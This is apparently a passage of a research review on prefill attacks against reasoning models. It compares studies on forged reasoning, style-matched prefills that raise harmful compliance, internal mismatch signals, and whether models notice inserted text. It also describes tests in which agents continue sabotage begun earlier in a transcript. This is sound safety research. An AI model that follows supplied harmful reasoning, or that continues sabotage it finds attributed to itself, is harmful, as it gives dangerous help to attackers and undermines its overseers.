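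### A second chance when the reasoning ends

Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026) reported in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* that when harmful reasoning was supplied on its own, Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave a harmful answer to 1 of 100 requests, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave none.

They suggest this happened because the supplied text stopped at the end of a sentence. Many words can follow a finished sentence, including those that begin a refusal, but far fewer can continue a half-written one. Suppose a model has ten equally likely ways to begin its answer and four are refusals. It will refuse 40% of the time. If it has to finish a sentence that already offers help, one continuation might have 95% of the probability, which leaves at most 5% for all the refusals.

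Brůna and colleagues did not measure these probabilities. An open choice can't fully explain their result, because it should produce a mixture of refusals and answers, as in the example, and the models refused almost every time. Something must have made refusal much more likely at that point. The harm signal over the request is an obvious candidate, because text after the request cannot change it.

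Forged reasoning is also a problem for this explanation, because it often succeeds without leaving the model an unfinished sentence to complete. The model may have a chance to return to refusing when a passage ends, but it won't necessarily do so.

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), a study from the research institute FAR.AI, provides more direct evidence of a second chance to refuse. When an attack on the reasoning section succeeded in DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.7 or Kimi-K2-Thinking, the model typically wrote harmful material in its reasoning and then often refused in its answer. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that most well-aligned models refused once inserted tokens reopened the assistant's turn. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* reports the opposite pattern in poorly aligned models, whose refusal signal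 drops at the end of their own reasoning.

A model may produce harmful material in its reasoning but refuse in its final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted such cases as successful attacks because the harmful material was typically well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code. A study that scored only final answers would have counted them as refusals, so two studies can report very different success rates for similar behaviour.

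The result from Brůna and colleagues is also narrower than it first appears, because only DeepSeek V4 Flash received the text in its real reasoning section. The other two models received an imitation of one inside the answer.

Changing only the reasoning text reversed some refusals when Yang and colleagues tested R1-Llama-8B and when Reblitz-Richardson tested GPT-OSS-20B. Brůna and colleagues tested neither model, so differences in training could explain the contrast with their results. The source of the text could also explain it, because R1-Llama-8B wrote its own replacement reasoning under steering, whereas Brůna and colleagues used reasoning from an unrelated model.

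### Text in the model's own manner

Struppek and colleagues tested 23 kinds of generic text in GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning section. The model gave harmful help with only 25% of requests, even when a single successful attempt was enough for a request to count. With text written in the model's own style, the figure was 92.2%.

The 25% overstates how well generic text worked. The researchers tried five versions of each kind, or 115 attempts per request. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, p, then:

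1 − (1 − p)^115 = 0.25

This gives a p of about 0.0025, or one success in 400 attempts, so generic attempts almost always failed. Some requests were probably much easier than others, and the successes may have clustered on those.

The gap was smaller in Qwen3-Next Thinking. Text in the model's own style succeeded with 54.8% of requests, 22.4 percentage points more than the best single kind of generic text. But all the generic kinds together reached 75%, so this model depended much less on a close fit. Model size doesn't seem to explain such differences, since larger models were about as vulnerable as smaller ones in most of the model families Struppek and colleagues compared.

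When generic text failed on GPT-OSS-120B, the model usually explained briefly in its reasoning why the request was not allowed, and then refused. It had returned to refusing before the reasoning ended, so this kind of failure doesn't depend on the boundary between reasoning and answer.

Style may explain why fit matters, since models rely heavily on style to distinguish their own reasoning from other text. A model might treat generic text as someone else's writing, even inside real reasoning tags. Alternatively, it might treat text that resembles its own reasoning as a completed safety check, but still have to do the check after generic text. The comparison cannot separate these explanations because the two kinds of text differed in content as well as style. Measuring the CoTness of both would help, since a large difference would favour the explanation based on style.

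### Checking the reasoning against the request

GPT-OSS-120B may also represent internally whether its reasoning fits the request. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models*, a 2026 workshop paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, identifies three separate directions in the model's residual stream. The first tracks how harmful the request seems before the model starts to reason, the second is an ordinary refusal direction, and the third, called the mismatch direction, tracks whether the reasoning is coherent with the request.

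The mismatch signal appears to govern how much the model relies on its reasoning. When the researchers increased the signal by steering, the model began expressing self-doubt and reasoning in loops. When they reduced it, the model complied abruptly. They conclude that refusal in this model comes from an early assessment of harm, the written reasoning, and a link between them that determines whether the reasoning can override the early assessment.

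On this account, supplied reasoning would fail when it clashes too strongly with the request. If the reasoning describes a plainly harmful request as routine, the mismatch signal would rise and the model would give the reasoning less weight.

A mismatch signal requires more than separate readings of harm in the request and in the reasoning. In a simple scoring scheme, a harmful request scores 1 and a harmless one scores 0, while the reasoning scores 1 if it treats the request as harmful and 0 if it doesn't.

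| Request | Reasoning | Sum of scores | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (1) | Treats it as harmful (1) | 2 | No |
| Harmful (1) | Treats it as harmless (0) | 1 | Yes |
| Harmless (0) | Treats it as harmful (1) | 1 | Yes |
| Harmless (0) | Treats it as harmless (0) | 0 | No |

Both mismatched cases sum to 1, while the matched cases sum to 0 and 2, so no single cut-off can separate the two groups. Weighting the two scores differently doesn't help. If one direction in the activations separates all four cases correctly, the model must already have compared the request with the reasoning. An experiment needs both kinds of mismatch to show this, because with harmful requests alone, a direction that only recorded "the reasoning treats this as harmless" would give the same readings.

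The steering results give some support to this account but don't establish it. Steering along the refusal direction also made the model deliberate endlessly, so this behavior is not specific to the mismatch signal. Increasing the mismatch signal also produced doubt rather than refusal, so something else, perhaps the early impression of harm, would have to turn that doubt into a refusal.

This kind of check may also be weak or missing in other models. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 models that Yang, Lee and colleagues tested often continued the supplied reasoning even when it was about an unrelated question, which is a very clear mismatch.

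### Noticing text that somebody else wrote

A model might resist supplied reasoning because it notices that the reasoning is not its own. Napa and colleagues found that four open models were only slightly better than chance at spotting altered reasoning. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight other models and measured noticing and resisting separately.

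A model that refuses to continue harmful text may be reacting to the harm rather than to the text's origin. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiment by using harmless choices, such as tea or coffee. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way in all seven phrasings. They then supplied text arguing for or against that choice and placed it in the reasoning, at the start of the answer, or in an earlier turn.

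The researchers counted resistance when the model's final choice differed from the one the text favoured. To measure detection, they asked the model afterwards whether somebody had inserted any of its text, and they scored the replies by balanced accuracy:

Balanced accuracy = ½ (share of inserted text flagged + share of genuine text accepted)

Claude Opus 4.5 flagged about 35% of the supplied reasoning that opposed its preference and none of the text it had written itself, so it scored about 68%. A model that guesses or never flags anything scores 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted the supplied reasoning 48.6% of the time.

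Detecting the supplied text and resisting it were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08 across all models and conditions. When the text was reasoning, Opus 4.5 resisted it without detecting it in 25% of cases and detected it without resisting it in 11%.

The two also responded to different features of the text. Wang and colleagues compared the effect of having other models reword the supplied text, while keeping its argument, with the effect of arguing against the model's preference. The table gives odds ratios for the four models that detected insertions better than chance. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio of 4.7 would raise a 20% chance to about 54%.

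| Model | Detection: another model's style | Detection: opposes preference | Resistance: another model's style | Resistance: opposes preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 13.5 |

In the Claude models, an unfamiliar style made detection much more likely but had little consistent effect on resistance. Conflict with the model's preference had a large effect on resistance in every model, partly because of how resistance is measured. When the text supports a model's preference, the model can resist only by abandoning a choice it had made seven times out of seven.

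A model can reject supplied reasoning without recognising that it came from someone else, and this is even clearer when more is at stake. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with moral judgements and statements about matters such as seeking power. Opus 4.5 resisted 86.8% of the supplied reasoning that opposed its views, but its detection score was 52.7%, close to guessing. When it objected openly, it criticised the question or treated the text as its own mistake, and almost never attributed the text to anyone else.

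The detection scores may also overstate how well Opus 4.5 would notice text inserted into its real reasoning section. As in Brůna and colleagues' experiment, the Claude models received imitation reasoning inside the visible answer. In 97% of its explanations for suspecting this text, Opus 4.5 cited an unusual structure, mainly the visible reasoning tag, which real prefilled reasoning would not contain.

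However, the model can detect more than the standard question shows. When Opus 4.5 could reason before it judged the text, its score on supplied reasoning rose from 72% to 96% in one comparison. A warning in the system prompt also raised its resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points, depending on where the text appeared. In Ye and colleagues' follow-up, by contrast, a warning hardly reduced the success of forged reasoning on OpenAI models.

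Models rarely use this ability unless prompted to. Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies, so models would usually not comment on an attacker's text.

### Why did Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never comply?

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2025, gave harmful answers to at most 1% of requests in every condition that Brůna and colleagues tested. They suggest that it may be aware of prefills, but results from Wang and colleagues make this explanation unlikely. When Wang and colleagues rewrote the supplied text in pirate dialect, Haiku 4.5 flagged only 37% of it, compared with 93% for Opus 4.5 and nearly 100% for Sonnet 4.5.

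The boundary between reasoning and answer cannot be the main explanation either. Haiku 4.5 also resisted when the attacker's text included the opening of the answer, so the model was already past that boundary when it began to write. In 8% of cases in one condition, it started to comply and then stopped, which suggests it can recover partway through an answer.

Haiku 4.5 may have resisted because the supplied reasoning didn't match its own style. Brůna and colleagues did not test reasoning written in that style, and GPT-OSS-120B also looked resistant until researchers tried text that matched its style.

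The most likely of the four explanations seems to be that the model checks the content against the request. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave models 500 transcripts in which an AI agent had begun to do something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research, and presented the earlier turns as the model's own. Haiku 4.5 avoided continuing the bad behaviour about 92% of the time, compared with about 76% for Sonnet 4.5, a larger model, and 58% for the older Claude 3 Haiku. Haiku 4.5 explicitly acknowledged the earlier wrongdoing in about 38% of cases.

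Wang and colleagues think that Haiku 4.5's more recent safety training probably explains its lead over Sonnet 4.5. Such training could teach a model to stop partway through harmful text, no matter who wrote the earlier part. Qi and colleagues had a similar aim when they trained on refusals that begin partway through an answer. Outside researchers cannot read Haiku 4.5's activations, so it is unclear whether it has anything like GPT-OSS-120B's mismatch signal.

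Some of the resistance may also come from outside the model. Brůna and colleagues tested all three models through their developers' services, which can include separate safety filters. Google's filters were off by default for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, but users could not turn off the safeguards on Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic tests for this weakness, and its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on assistant prefills. But resistance doesn't improve with every new model. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, though more robust to misuse overall.
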